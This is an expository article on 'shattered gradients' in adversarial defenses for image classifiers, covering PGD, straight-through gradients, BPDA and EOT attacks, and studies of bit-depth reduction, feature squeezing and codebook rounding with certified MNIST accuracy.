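# Shattered gradients: adversarial defenses that preprocess the input with non-differentiable steps

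## Gradient attacks on a classifier with a preprocessing step

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label, such as "turtle" or "rifle". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term and showed that alterations too small for a person to see could change a neural network's predictions. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. Researchers have since proposed many defenses. One family leaves the classifier as it is and adds a step before it, such as rounding the pixel values, compressing the image with JPEG, or rebuilding it from patches of clean images. This step is meant to remove the attacker's small change before the image reaches the classifier.

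Steps like these also interfere with strong attacks, which usually follow the gradient. The gradient is a list of slopes that give, for each pixel value, how much the classifier's error rises when that value rises a little. A rounding step makes these slopes zero, undefined or wrong, so an attack that relies on them fails. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) called such gradients shattered and showed that the attack's failure is poor evidence of robustness, since an attacker who works around the gradient can often still find images that the defended system misclassifies.

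### Budgets and projected gradient descent

Any claim of robustness depends on what the attacker may do. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ measure, no pixel value may change by more than ε. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 allows each value to change by about 8 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. Under the ℓ2 measure, ε limits the square root of the summed squared changes across the whole image, which some authors then divide by the size of the image. A white-box attacker knows the classifier, its weights and the defense. If the defense is random, Athalye and colleagues let this attacker know the distribution of the random choices but not the choices themselves.

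*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why such small budgets are enough, using only a linear model. Suppose the model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its contributions cancel on average. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same explanation to apply, and uses it to derive a one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack computes the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the classifier is) and moves every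 pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. In the paper's best-known example, an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, is enough to change the network's label.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe an attack as a maximization problem: among all changes within the budget, find the one with the highest loss. PGD approaches it by the update

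x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t))) ],

where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and Π returns the result to the allowed region if the step has left it. To see how far one can trust the method, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

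The conjecture is only about how PGD compares with other attacks that use gradients. If a defense makes the gradients useless, all of these attacks fail, but an attacker with another source of information may still succeed. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under a given attack, is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack. The bound can be very loose if the attack is weak.

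### The chain rule for f(g(x))

Write g for the preprocessor and f for the base classifier. The composite classifier, which is the system the attacker faces, computes z = g(x) and then f(z). Let L(z) stand for the loss of the base classifier on the input z, given the true label. If x is a single number, the chain rule gives the slope of the composite loss:

d/dx L(g(x)) = L′(g(x)) · g′(x).

For an image, g′ becomes a matrix J(x) (the Jacobian), with one entry for each pair of an input value and an output value, and the formula becomes

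∇ L(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · (∇L)(g(x)).

The vector on the right is the gradient of the base classifier at the preprocessed image. It is usually usable for an attack, but the attacker only gets it after it is multiplied by J(x), the derivative of g. When g is smooth, this causes little trouble, and differentiating through both g and the base classifier is often enough to defeat the defense. When every entry of J(x) is zero, the product is zero too, however steep the base classifier's loss is. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD takes steps of length zero and returns the image it started from.

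Goodfellow and colleagues had met the same obstacle in 2014, but in their attack rather than in a defense. The attack uses the sign function, whose derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, so when they trained networks against the attack, gradient descent could not account for how it would change with the weights.

### Three examples with one number

Suppose the image is a single number x with true label A. The base classifier takes an input z and outputs B if z is above 0.5 and A otherwise. For simplicity, let the loss be L(z) = z. Its slope is 1 everywhere, and the attacker tries to increase z.

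**Zero derivative.** The preprocessor is a quantizer, g(x) = round(3x)/3, which rounds x to the nearest of the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each level is called a codeword, and the set of inputs that round to it is its cell. At x = 0.45 the output is 1/3 and the label is A. The quantizer is constant inside this cell, which runs from 1/6 to 1/2, so g′(0.45) = 0 and the composite slope is 1 · 0 = 0. With a budget of 0.06, PGD started at 0.45 therefore stays at 0.45. But x = 0.51 is within the budget, and there g(0.51) = 2/3 and the composite classifier outputs B. The undefended classifier also switches from A to B at 0.5, so in this example the rounding disables the attack without adding any robustness.

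**Undefined derivative.** At x = 0.5 the output of g jumps from 1/3 to 2/3. The slope between 0.5 − h and 0.5 + h is (1/3)/(2h), which is about 17 for h = 0.01 and about 167 for h = 0.001. It grows without limit as h shrinks, so g has no derivative at 0.5. A quantizer's output changes only at jumps like this one, where the derivative is undefined, and the derivative is zero everywhere else. The label at exactly x = 0.5 depends on how the software rounds ties. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, rounds a value halfway between two integers to the even one, so 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 becomes 2, g(0.5) is 2/3, and the label is already B.

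A preprocessor's derivative can exist almost everywhere and still mislead an attacker. An example is q(x) = 2·round(x) − x, where round now gives the nearest integer. In the cell around an integer n, the function equals 2n − x, which has slope −1. It jumps up by 2 at each boundary between cells, so q(x + 1) = q(x) + 1. The function therefore rises overall at the same rate as x, although it falls at almost every point. Suppose x = 0.4 and the budget is 0.2. Then q(0.4) = −0.4 and the label is A. The gradient is −1, so PGD moves x down to 0.2, where the projection stops it. The loss has risen from −0.4 to −0.2, but the label is still A. A larger budget would not help this attacker, since q never exceeds 0.5 anywhere below 0.4. Moving x up to 0.6 instead gives q(0.6) = 1.4 and changes the label to B.

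An attacker who monitored the size of the gradient would notice the problem at x = 0.45 in the rounding example. With q, the same attacker would see a gradient of ordinary size and a loss that rises as expected.

The rounding example extends to whole networks. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) placed the staircase function ceil(cx)/c in front of an undefended network as a thought experiment. CLEVER is a score that estimates a network's robustness from the size of its gradients at randomly sampled points. Every sampled gradient is zero with probability one, so the score indicates high robustness, although by assumption the network is very sensitive to its input. With c = 255, the staircase only reduces the input to 8 bits of precision. Images that already have 8 bits per value pass through unchanged (apart from numerical error),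 so the network gives the same answers on them as before, including on adversarial ones. Replacing each vertical jump with a steep, narrow ramp makes the function continuous, but the score is still misleading because the chance of sampling a point on a ramp can be made arbitrarily small.

### What the software returns

Attackers usually compute gradients with automatic differentiation software, which runs the network on an input (the forward pass) and records each operation. It then goes through the record in reverse, multiplying the derivatives of the operations together (the backward pass). This is the chain rule, and it is valid only if every operation has a derivative.

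Automatic differentiation software returns a gradient of zero for rounding. *Advanced Automatic Differentiation in JAX*, by Mikulik and Hessel, gives an example in the Python library JAX where rounding 3.2 returns 3.0 with a gradient of 0.0, which is the correct derivative. Rounding has no derivative at its jumps, so the library needs a rule for choosing a value there. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* lists several such rules in order of priority. If a function is defined at a point but has no derivative there, and is not convex or concave nearby, PyTorch fills in the gradient by continuity from the surrounding points, or picks one arbitrarily if several values are possible. This rule also gives zero for rounding, because the slope is zero on both sides of a jump.

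Neither case need produce an error message. The attack finishes, accuracy barely changes, and a researcher who does not inspect the gradients may report the result as robustness. Goodfellow calls such outcomes silent failures when discussing CLEVER and numerical error that erases gradients in theoretically smooth networks, but the term also applies to an ordinary PGD run.

### The term "shattered gradients"

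Gradient masking is any property of a model that prevents an attacker from getting useful gradients, even though inputs the model misclassifies may still exist. The gradients may be tiny, noisy, or point in the wrong direction. Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the design of the defense makes masking unavoidable, rather than the network learning unhelpful gradients during training.

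"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" defines shattered gradients as one of three kinds of obfuscated gradient. A defense shatters gradients, intentionally or not, when it is non-differentiable, introduces numerical instability, or otherwise makes the gradient "nonexistent or incorrect". The definition also includes defenses made of differentiable operations if following the gradient does not maximize the loss globally, so it covers the function q even though q is differentiable inside each cell. The other two kinds are stochastic gradients, which vary with random choices made at test time, and vanishing or exploding gradients, which arise when a defense chains so many computations that the product of their derivatives becomes extremely small or large.

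*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) had already used the phrase for a difficulty in training deep networks. In a plain network of rectifier units (units that output zero for any negative input) with random starting weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. In a very deep network the gradients resemble white noise, and training methods that rely on similar gradients at nearby points work badly. The paper addresses this through the architecture and the starting weights. The problem involves no attacker or preprocessor, and the literature on defenses uses the phrase in the 2018 sense.

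### The straight-through gradient

An attacker who cannot use the derivative of g can put another one in its place. Most preprocessors are meant to leave the image looking much the same, or the classifier would lose accuracy on ordinary inputs. So g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues take the derivative of both sides and treat the derivative of g as that of the identity function, which is 1 for a single number and the identity matrix for an image. The troublesome factor then drops out of the chain rule:

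∇ L(g(x)) ≈ (∇L)(g(x)).

The attacker preprocesses the current image, computes the gradient of the base classifier at the result, and applies that gradient to the image as it was before preprocessing. This is called the straight-through gradient, and Bengio, Léonard and Courville described the same method in 2013 for propagating gradients through units with no useful derivative.

In the rounding example, it gives a slope of 1 at x = 0.45. Steps of 0.02 take x to 0.47, 0.49 and then 0.51, where the label changes to B. For q at x = 0.4, it also gives a slope of 1 instead of −1, and steps of 0.05 take x to 0.55, where q is 1.45 and the label is B.

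The derivation is not rigorous, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. Rounding to four levels, for example, never moves x by more than 1/6, but its derivative is 0, not 1. If g(x) never differs from x by more than δ, the average slope of g between two points a distance h apart is within 2δ/h of 1. The identity is therefore a good guide to how g changes over distances much longer than δ, but over much shorter distances the bound is too loose to be useful. If an input is deep inside a wide cell, the perturbation budget may be too small to move it out, whatever gradient the attack uses. Athalye and colleagues argue on practical grounds that the approximation, though imperfect at each step, is good enough over many steps to produce adversarial examples.

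Mikulik and Hessel implement the trick in one line of code by writing the rounded value as x + stop_gradient(round(x) − x), where stop_gradient makes the software treat the bracketed expression as a constant. The two copies of x cancel on the forward pass, leaving the rounded value. On the backward pass, only the first x contributes to the gradient, and its derivative is 1. For an input of 3.2, the function still returns 3.0, but the reported gradient is now 1.0. A contributor to the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.round() gradient* gives the equivalent line for PyTorch, in answer to people who want to train networks with rounded outputs.

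### BPDA and EOT

Some preprocessors do not return anything close to their input. A step may turn each pixel value into a list of zeros and ones, for example, and then the identity function does not even have the right number of outputs. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the general method. The attacker looks for a differentiable function h with h(x) ≈ g(x), runs the real g on the forward pass, and uses the derivative of h on the backward pass:

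∇ L(g(x)) ≈ H(x)ᵀ · (∇L)(g(x)), where H is the Jacobian of h.

With h(x) = x, BPDA gives the straight-through gradient. For a quantizer with a limited range, an attacker might prefer a function with slope 1 inside the range and 0 outside it, since pushing a value beyond the last level doesn't change the output. BPDA also works on a layer inside the network, and Athalye and colleagues note that it can help with a layer that is differentiable but has an unhelpful derivative. Because each step is slightly wrong, a BPDA attack often needs more steps than an ordinary one.

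Replacing g with h on both passes gives a smooth model, but its labels can disagree with those of the real system in either direction. Suppose the base classifier outputs B above 0.4, and the preprocessor rounds to the four levels as before. At x = 0.45 the model without rounding outputs B, so an attacker using it would stop there, believing the attack had succeeded, but the real system rounds 0.45 to 1/3 and outputs A. Now suppose the threshold is 0.6. At x = 0.51 the real system rounds up to 2/3 and outputs B, but the model without rounding outputs A, so the attacker would miss a working adversarial example. Running the real g on the forward pass keeps the loss and the label correct, and evaluates the base classifier's gradient at the image that classifier receives. Athalye and colleagues found that replacing g on both passes was completely ineffective against one defense and many times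 less effective than BPDA against another.

When the preprocessor is random, the attacker also uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes the average result over all the random transformations instead of the result under one of them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced EOT to make images and 3D-printed objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws several transformations, computes a gradient through each, and moves along the mean gradient. If the transformations are also non-differentiable, the attacker can use BPDA to approximate each gradient.

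### The 2018 study

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They left out two papers with provable guarantees and one that claimed security only against attackers without access to the model. One of the nine is strictly speaking a method for detecting adversarial examples and was not presented as a defense.

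They tested each defense under the threat model in its own paper, with the same kind of limit on changes to the image and on a dataset for which the paper claimed robustness. This makes the results harder to dismiss, since almost any classifier fails if the attacker may change the image enough. On the smaller datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs), they attacked the entire test set and counted any wrong label as a success. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in many categories, they attacked 1,000 random test images and tried to produce one particular wrong label, chosen at random, which is harder. They ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps.

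Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partly. The other two defenses used adversarial training (training the network on adversarial examples), and the attacks did not reduce their claimed robustness. The tally covers one year of one conference and mixes all three kinds of obfuscated gradient, so it does not measure how often preprocessing fails. But it shows that peer review and an evaluation with iterative attacks had not been enough to catch the problem.

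The study also lists symptoms that evaluators can check for, several of which appear in the one-number examples. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can replace the whole image, but PGD stuck at x = 0.45 fails at every budget, so a larger budget does not raise its success rate. Random search should not beat a gradient attack, yet about one in twelve random points between 0.39 and 0.51 receives the label B. In real networks, two further warning signs are a one-step attack that does better than an iterative one, and a transfer attack, computed on another model, that does better than a white-box attack. Athalye and colleagues caution that the list may not catch every case. They also note that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, whereas a defender has to show that no attack within the threat model can succeed.

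## Bit-depth reduction

The simplest of these preprocessors rounds every pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. With pixel values between 0 and 1, rounding to k levels is the function

g(x) = ⌊(k − 1)·x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1),

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Reducing an image to b bits means using k = 2ᵇ levels. Neighboring levels are Δ = 1/(k − 1) apart, and the boundaries between cells lie halfway between them. At 1 bit the only levels are 0 and 1, with a single boundary at 0.5, so every value becomes black or white. At 3 bits there are 8 levels, and the spacing of 1/7 equals about 36 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit file. A color image has three values per pixel, and the formula applies to each of them separately.

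Rounding erases a small change to a value in the middle of a cell. But near a boundary, a small change can move the value into the next cell, and rounding then enlarges the change to a full step of Δ. Whether the defense works depends on how many values an attacker can find near boundaries.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) proposed rounding as one of two "squeezers" in *Feature Squeezing*. The other was smoothing, for example with a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighborhood. They reasoned that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that merging many possible inputs into one leaves an attacker fewer to choose from.

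They first tested the squeezers as plain preprocessors. For each dataset, they took 100 images that the network classified correctly and ran up to eleven attacks on them. The attacker knew the network but not the squeezer. On MNIST, rounding to 1 bit raised average accuracy on the attacked images from 13.0% to 62.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 99.43% to 99.33%. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.3% to 44.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 94.8% to 93.1%. On ImageNet, 4 bits raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.8% to 52.1%.

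These averages combine very different results for different attacks. On CIFAR-10, rounding to 4 bits restored the right label for 84% of the images from the Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. It did so for only 21% and 29% of the images from two cruder methods that change pixels by a fixed amount. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops soon after the image crosses into the wrong class, so a slight disturbance can push the image back. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) made the same observation about the smoothing squeezer in a companion note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, where they wrote that squeezing is so effective against these attacks partly because the attacks make such small changes. An attacker who knows this can push the image further into the wrong class.

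Xu and colleagues did not recommend rounding on its own. They pointed out that an attacker facing a 1-bit squeezer could submit an image that looks uniformly gray, with every value at 0.49 or 0.51. Rounding would turn it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

Xu and colleagues actually proposed a detector. It runs the network on the original image and the squeezed one, then adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities. If the network gives two classes the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 before squeezing, and 0.2 and 0.8 after it, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The score runs from 0 to 2, and a high score suggests an attack. With several squeezers, the detector uses the highest score. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them would score above it.

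The best MNIST detector combined 1-bit rounding with a 2×2 median filter and flagged 98.2% of the successful adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the best detectors used 5-bit rounding and two kinds of smoothing, and flagged 84.5% and 85.9%. Rounding contributed much less on these color images. On CIFAR-10, the median filter alone flagged 83.6%, while rounding alone flagged at most 44.6%, at 4 bits.

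### How many values can cross a boundary

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a value and may change it by at most ε, where ε is smaller than Δ. The rounded value changes only if the original lies within ε below a rounding boundary. The boundaries are Δ apart, so if the values are spread evenly, the attacker can push a fraction ε/Δ of them across. The same fraction applies when the attacker wants to lower a value. Each rounded value that changes moves by Δ and the rest stay the same, so the average shift is (ε/Δ)·Δ = ε. This equals the average shift without rounding, where every value moves by ε.

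For ε = 8/255 and a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the numbers are as follows.

| Levels | Spacing Δ, in steps of 1/255 | Share that can cross in the wanted direction | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 255 | 3% | 96 |
| 8 | 36.4 | 22% | 675 |
| 16 | 17 | 47% | 1,446 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 97% | 2,988 |

With fewer levels, the attacker changes fewer values but moves each one further. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the attacker can therefore shift the weighted sum by the same amount on average as without rounding, provided that a value's position in its cell is independent of its weight. An image has enough values that the actual shift is usually close to this average. With 8 levels and weights of equal size, the typical deviation is about 3%.

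The calculation illustrates how rounding can fail to help, but it is not a prediction for real networks, which are at best roughly linear over short distances. A jump of 36 brightness steps may be well outside that range.

The assumption of an even spread also fails badly on MNIST, where most pixels are black or nearly white, so rounding does remove most of the attacker's options. Xu and colleagues noted that a change of 0.3 cannot alter the 1-bit version of a pixel whose original value is below 0.2 or above 0.8. If the values were evenly spread, about 470 of the 784 pixels would lie between those limits, half of them on the side that suits the attacker. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) counted the pixels that an attacker could move to the other level and found only about 47 in the median MNIST image.

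### An adaptive attack and a dispute about budgets

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked feature squeezing with full knowledge of it. Their optimizer minimized the squared ℓ2 size of the change to the image plus a penalty for failing to produce a wrong label. Rounding would have reduced the penalty's gradient to zero, so they ran the optimizer on the network without the rounding step. After every step they rounded the current image and checked whether the network misclassified the result. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack isn't guaranteed to succeed, because the optimizer doesn't account for rounding and has to come across images that stay misclassified after it.

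The attack succeeded on every test image at the settings Xu and colleagues had favored. On MNIST at 1 bit, the mean ℓ2 distortion was 3.86, compared with 1.38 for the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 at 3 bits, it was 0.945, compared with 0.214. Milder rounding had little effect. On MNIST, the distortion was 1.69 at 2 bits, with 99% success, and between 1.33 and 1.44 from 3 to 7 bits.

Strong rounding therefore made this attack's distortions roughly three to four times as large. These figures are upper bounds on the distortion an attacker needs, and the CIFAR-10 bound is probably loose. When He and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 detector that combined 3-bit rounding with a 2×2 median filter, they again succeeded on every image, with a mean distortion of only 0.601. An image that evades this detector must get similar predictions before and after rounding, so it will usually fool the rounding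 defense too. The first search must therefore have missed closer adversarial examples. The adversarial images also had a lower average detection score than the clean ones (0.168 against 0.225).

He and colleagues also tried searching directly among rounded images. They assigned a probability to every level for each pixel value, sampled an image, and used gradients to adjust the probabilities. This attack also succeeded every time on MNIST, but with a mean distortion of 7.49 at 1 bit. Some of that distortion is unavoidable because the method always outputs a rounded image, and rounding a clean MNIST image to 1 bit already moves it by 2.57.

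In the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues replied that this attacker could change any pixel without limit. They ran the attack against their own MNIST network, with the detector threshold at 0.0029 instead of the 0.3076 He and colleagues had faced. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label counted, and 44% and 24% of the time for two choices of target label. The successful images had very large changes, averaging between 0.79 and 0.89 in ℓ∞ size. When Xu and colleagues clipped the changes to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the success rates fell to 1%, 0% and 0%.

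The reply is right about the missing ℓ∞ limit, but the last three figures are poor evidence about the best attack within it, because He and colleagues designed their search to keep the ℓ2 distance small. Clipping its results to an ℓ∞ limit afterwards is much weaker than searching within that limit from the start. The reply also covers only MNIST, where rounding has the best chance of working. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.945 spread evenly over the image would change each value by about 4 brightness steps, although He and colleagues do not report how evenly it was spread.

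Xu and colleagues suggested adding randomness to make attacks harder still. Drawing the 1-bit cutoff from a normal distribution around 0.5 reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimized against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together raised it back to 46.5%, but changed the images even more.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) tested the detectors and thresholds of Xu and colleagues against standard attacks that were not designed to counter squeezing. The attacks were only made stronger, either by requiring a larger margin in favor of the wrong class or by raising the ℓ∞ budget. At the margin Xu and colleagues had used, the Carlini–Wagner attack got past the MNIST detector 0% of the time and the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time, counting any wrong label as a success. At the largest margins tested, the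 rates were 87% and 100%. An iterative ℓ∞ attack reached 100% on both datasets. It needed changes of 0.9 on MNIST, which visibly damaged the digits, but only 0.07 (about 18 brightness steps) on CIFAR-10. The objection about unlimited changes is therefore partly valid for MNIST but much weaker for color photographs.

### Rounding under an attack with usable gradients

Chen and colleagues measured what remains of the defense when the attacker has both a fixed ℓ∞ budget and a usable gradient. They used BPDA with a soft version of rounding on the backward pass:

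h(x) = Σₜ cₜ·e^(−α|x − cₜ|) / Σₜ e^(−α|x − cₜ|),

where c₁ to cₖ are the levels. This is a weighted average of all the levels in which nearer ones count for more, and it approaches true rounding as α grows. With two levels and α = 10, their setting for MNIST, the slope is 5 at the boundary, about 2 at x = 0.4 and only 0.05 at x = 0.2. The substitute thus assigns the largest gradients to the pixels that are easiest to move across. Its slope is positive throughout the range, however, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same steps with the plain straight-through gradient.

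The attack budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing in the same format), both with 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 it was 2/255 for an ordinarily trained network and 8/255 for an adversarially trained one, both with 40 steps. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, it was 8/255 with 40 steps. On ImageNet it was 1/255 with a single step for the ordinary network and 4/255 with 10 steps for the adversarially trained one.

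On MNIST, rounding to two levels raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.4%, and to 80.9% after Chen and colleagues retrained it on rounded images. Clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. Rounding also raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from 92.7% to 97.3%. Rounding worked less well even on Fashion-MNIST, where the ordinary network's accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 38.1% but its clean accuracy fell by 14 points. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell from 71.5% to 66.5%.

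The CIFAR-10 results of Chen and colleagues appear below, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack second, in percent.

| Levels | Ordinary network, ε = 2/255 | Same network retrained on rounded images, ε = 2/255 | Adversarially trained network, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.0 / 4.2 | – | 87.3 / 45.5 |
| 32 | 94.4 / 4.5 | 94.8 / 6.1 | 87.2 / 47.2 |
| 16 | 92.7 / 6.7 | 94.2 / 13.8 | 87.1 / 47.1 |
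| 8 | 83.7 / 9.1 | 92.3 / 28.1 | 86.5 / 46.8 |
| 2 | 38.3 / 18.1 | 80.4 / 46.4 | 74.6 / 34.3 |

Rounding has an effect here, especially when the network is trained on rounded images. With 8 levels, retraining raises accuracy under attack from 4.2% to 28.1% and leaves clean accuracy about 3 points below the original. With two levels, accuracy under attack reaches 46.4%, but clean accuracy falls by almost 15 points. The adversarially trained network does about as well without rounding (45.5%), against an attack budget four times as large and with better clean accuracy. Rounding adds less than 2 points to that network at best, and rounding to two levels makes it worse.

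The pattern was similar on GTSRB. Rounding to 8 levels raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 7.8% to 18.3%, while the adversarially trained network gained 1 to 2 percentage points at 16 levels. The ordinary ImageNet network is a poor test, because the one-step attack left it with 27.5% accuracy even without rounding. With 8 levels, the adversarially trained ImageNet network's accuracy rose from 5.2% to 12.9%, a larger relative gain, but it still misclassified most images.

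*Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) claims that adversarial training on 2-bit inputs gives substantially more robustness against large perturbations than the same training on 8-bit inputs. Chen and colleagues' MNIST results fit this kind of claim better than their CIFAR-10 results do.

### Codebooks fitted to the data

Evenly spaced levels don't depend on the dataset, so rounding to them can erase the difference between classes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a dataset of one-pixel images in which one class lies near 0.6 and the other near 1. Rounding to 0 and 1 turns both classes into 1, although better-chosen levels would keep them apart.

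They therefore tried codebooks derived from the training images, in which each codeword is a full color. Their main algorithm picks the most frequent color in the training set, discards every pixel within a distance r of it, and repeats until it has k codewords. A second method uses k-medoids, a clustering algorithm that represents each cluster by one of its members.

The fitted codebooks did no better on CIFAR-10. With two levels per channel (8 colors), the retrained network had 80.4% clean accuracy and 46.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 81.6% and 43.4% for ten fitted colors. With eight levels per channel (512 colors), it had 92.3% and 28.1%, compared with 93.5% and 19.8% for 500 fitted colors. With an adversarially trained network, the best fitted codebook again added less than 2 points. The k-medoids codebooks performed about the same as the others, except on Fashion-MNIST, where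 they raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack from 38.1% to 48.4%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to a conflict between two requirements. Codewords must be far apart, or an attacker can easily move a pixel from one to another. They must also represent the images well, or the network loses accuracy. The researchers illustrate the conflict with a single pixel whose range consists of m narrow intervals that belong alternately to two classes. If there are far fewer codewords than intervals, each codeword covers both classes and accuracy is poor. If there are about as many, the codewords are so close together that a small change can move the pixel from one to another.

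Colors in CIFAR-10 do not form separate clusters that would ease this conflict. The training set contains about 4 million distinct colors, which are densest along the line of grays. With 300 codewords, an attacker can produce about 300²⁷⁶ different rounded images from the median CIFAR-10 image, as many as if the attacker could set 276 of its 1,024 pixels to any codeword. For the median MNIST image with two codewords, 47 movable pixels give 2⁴⁷ rounded images.

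Adversarial training on the rounded images did not solve the problem either. The retrained network reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on its training images but stayed below 50% on test images. Chen and colleagues suggest that training teaches the network the correct labels for the rounded images an attacker can reach from the training set, but that attacks on test images produce different rounded images.

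### A theorem for well-separated codewords

The same study proves that rounding works when the data are suitable. The theorem assumes an idealized way of producing images. Each pixel starts as one of k equally common true codewords, which are all at least Γ apart. It then receives random noise of size at most Γ/8, with large noise less likely than small noise.

Given enough training pixels, the frequency-based algorithm finds each true codeword to within an error ν, with high probability. The error depends on the spread of the noise, the number of codewords and the amount of data. If Γ is greater than 16ν, the theorem covers every attack with a budget of up to 5ν. Accuracy under such an attack is at least the base classifier's worst-case accuracy on noise-free images whose codewords have each moved by at most ν.

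The distances explain where the factor of 5 comes from. Noise puts a pixel at most Γ/8 from its true codeword, the attacker adds at most 5ν, and the estimated codeword is off by at most ν. Since ν is less than Γ/16, the attacked pixel lies less than

Γ/8 + 5Γ/16 + Γ/16 = Γ/2

from its own estimated codeword. By the same reasoning it lies more than Γ/2 from every other one. The preprocessor therefore picks the right codeword whatever the attacker does, and all images within the budget round to the same result. The base classifier still has to cope with slightly wrong colors, but these come from errors in the codebook and the attacker does not control them.

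Most pixels in MNIST are near black or white, so the dataset comes close to meeting the theorem's assumptions. CIFAR-10's pixel values do not cluster this way, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

### Certified accuracy on MNIST

Chen and colleagues also devised a certificate that works on individual images without assuming anything about how the data arose. Let c* be the codeword nearest to a pixel x. After a change of at most ε, the preprocessor can only assign that pixel a codeword c with

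|x − c| < |x − c*| + 2ε,

because the change can bring c closer by at most ε and push c* away by at most ε. Listing the possible codewords for every pixel gives a finite set that contains every rounded image the attacker could produce. If the base classifier labels all of them correctly, no attack within the budget can succeed, with or without gradients.

The list doubles in length with each pixel that has two options, so the computation soon becomes impractical. When the list exceeded a limit between 2²⁵ and 2³⁰, the researchers stopped and counted the image as not certified. They obtained the following results on the 10,000 MNIST test images with two codewords.

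| Budget ε | Certified | Undecided | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 0.43% | 2.14% |
| 0.10 | 96.43% | 1.3% | 2.27% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 29.18% | 1.81% |
| 0.20 | 24.96% | 74.38% | 0.66% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 89.48% | 0.15% |
| 0.30 | 4.31% | 95.67% | 0.02% |

At a budget of 0.10, the certified share was higher than the 94.18% that Chen and colleagues cite as the best previous result, which required a much more complicated method. With two gray levels, the attacker can reach every image on the list and so can cause each failure, and accuracy under the best possible attack must be between 96.4% and 97.7%. A statistical correction for the limited number of test images lowers the guarantee for new images to 94.97%, with 99% confidence.

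At 0.30 the certificate covers only 4.3% of the images, while an adversarially trained network with this codebook kept 97.2% accuracy under the BPDA attack, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. The small certified share reflects the length of the lists, since the researchers found actual failures for only 0.02% of the images.

### Codebooks for individual images, and recent tests

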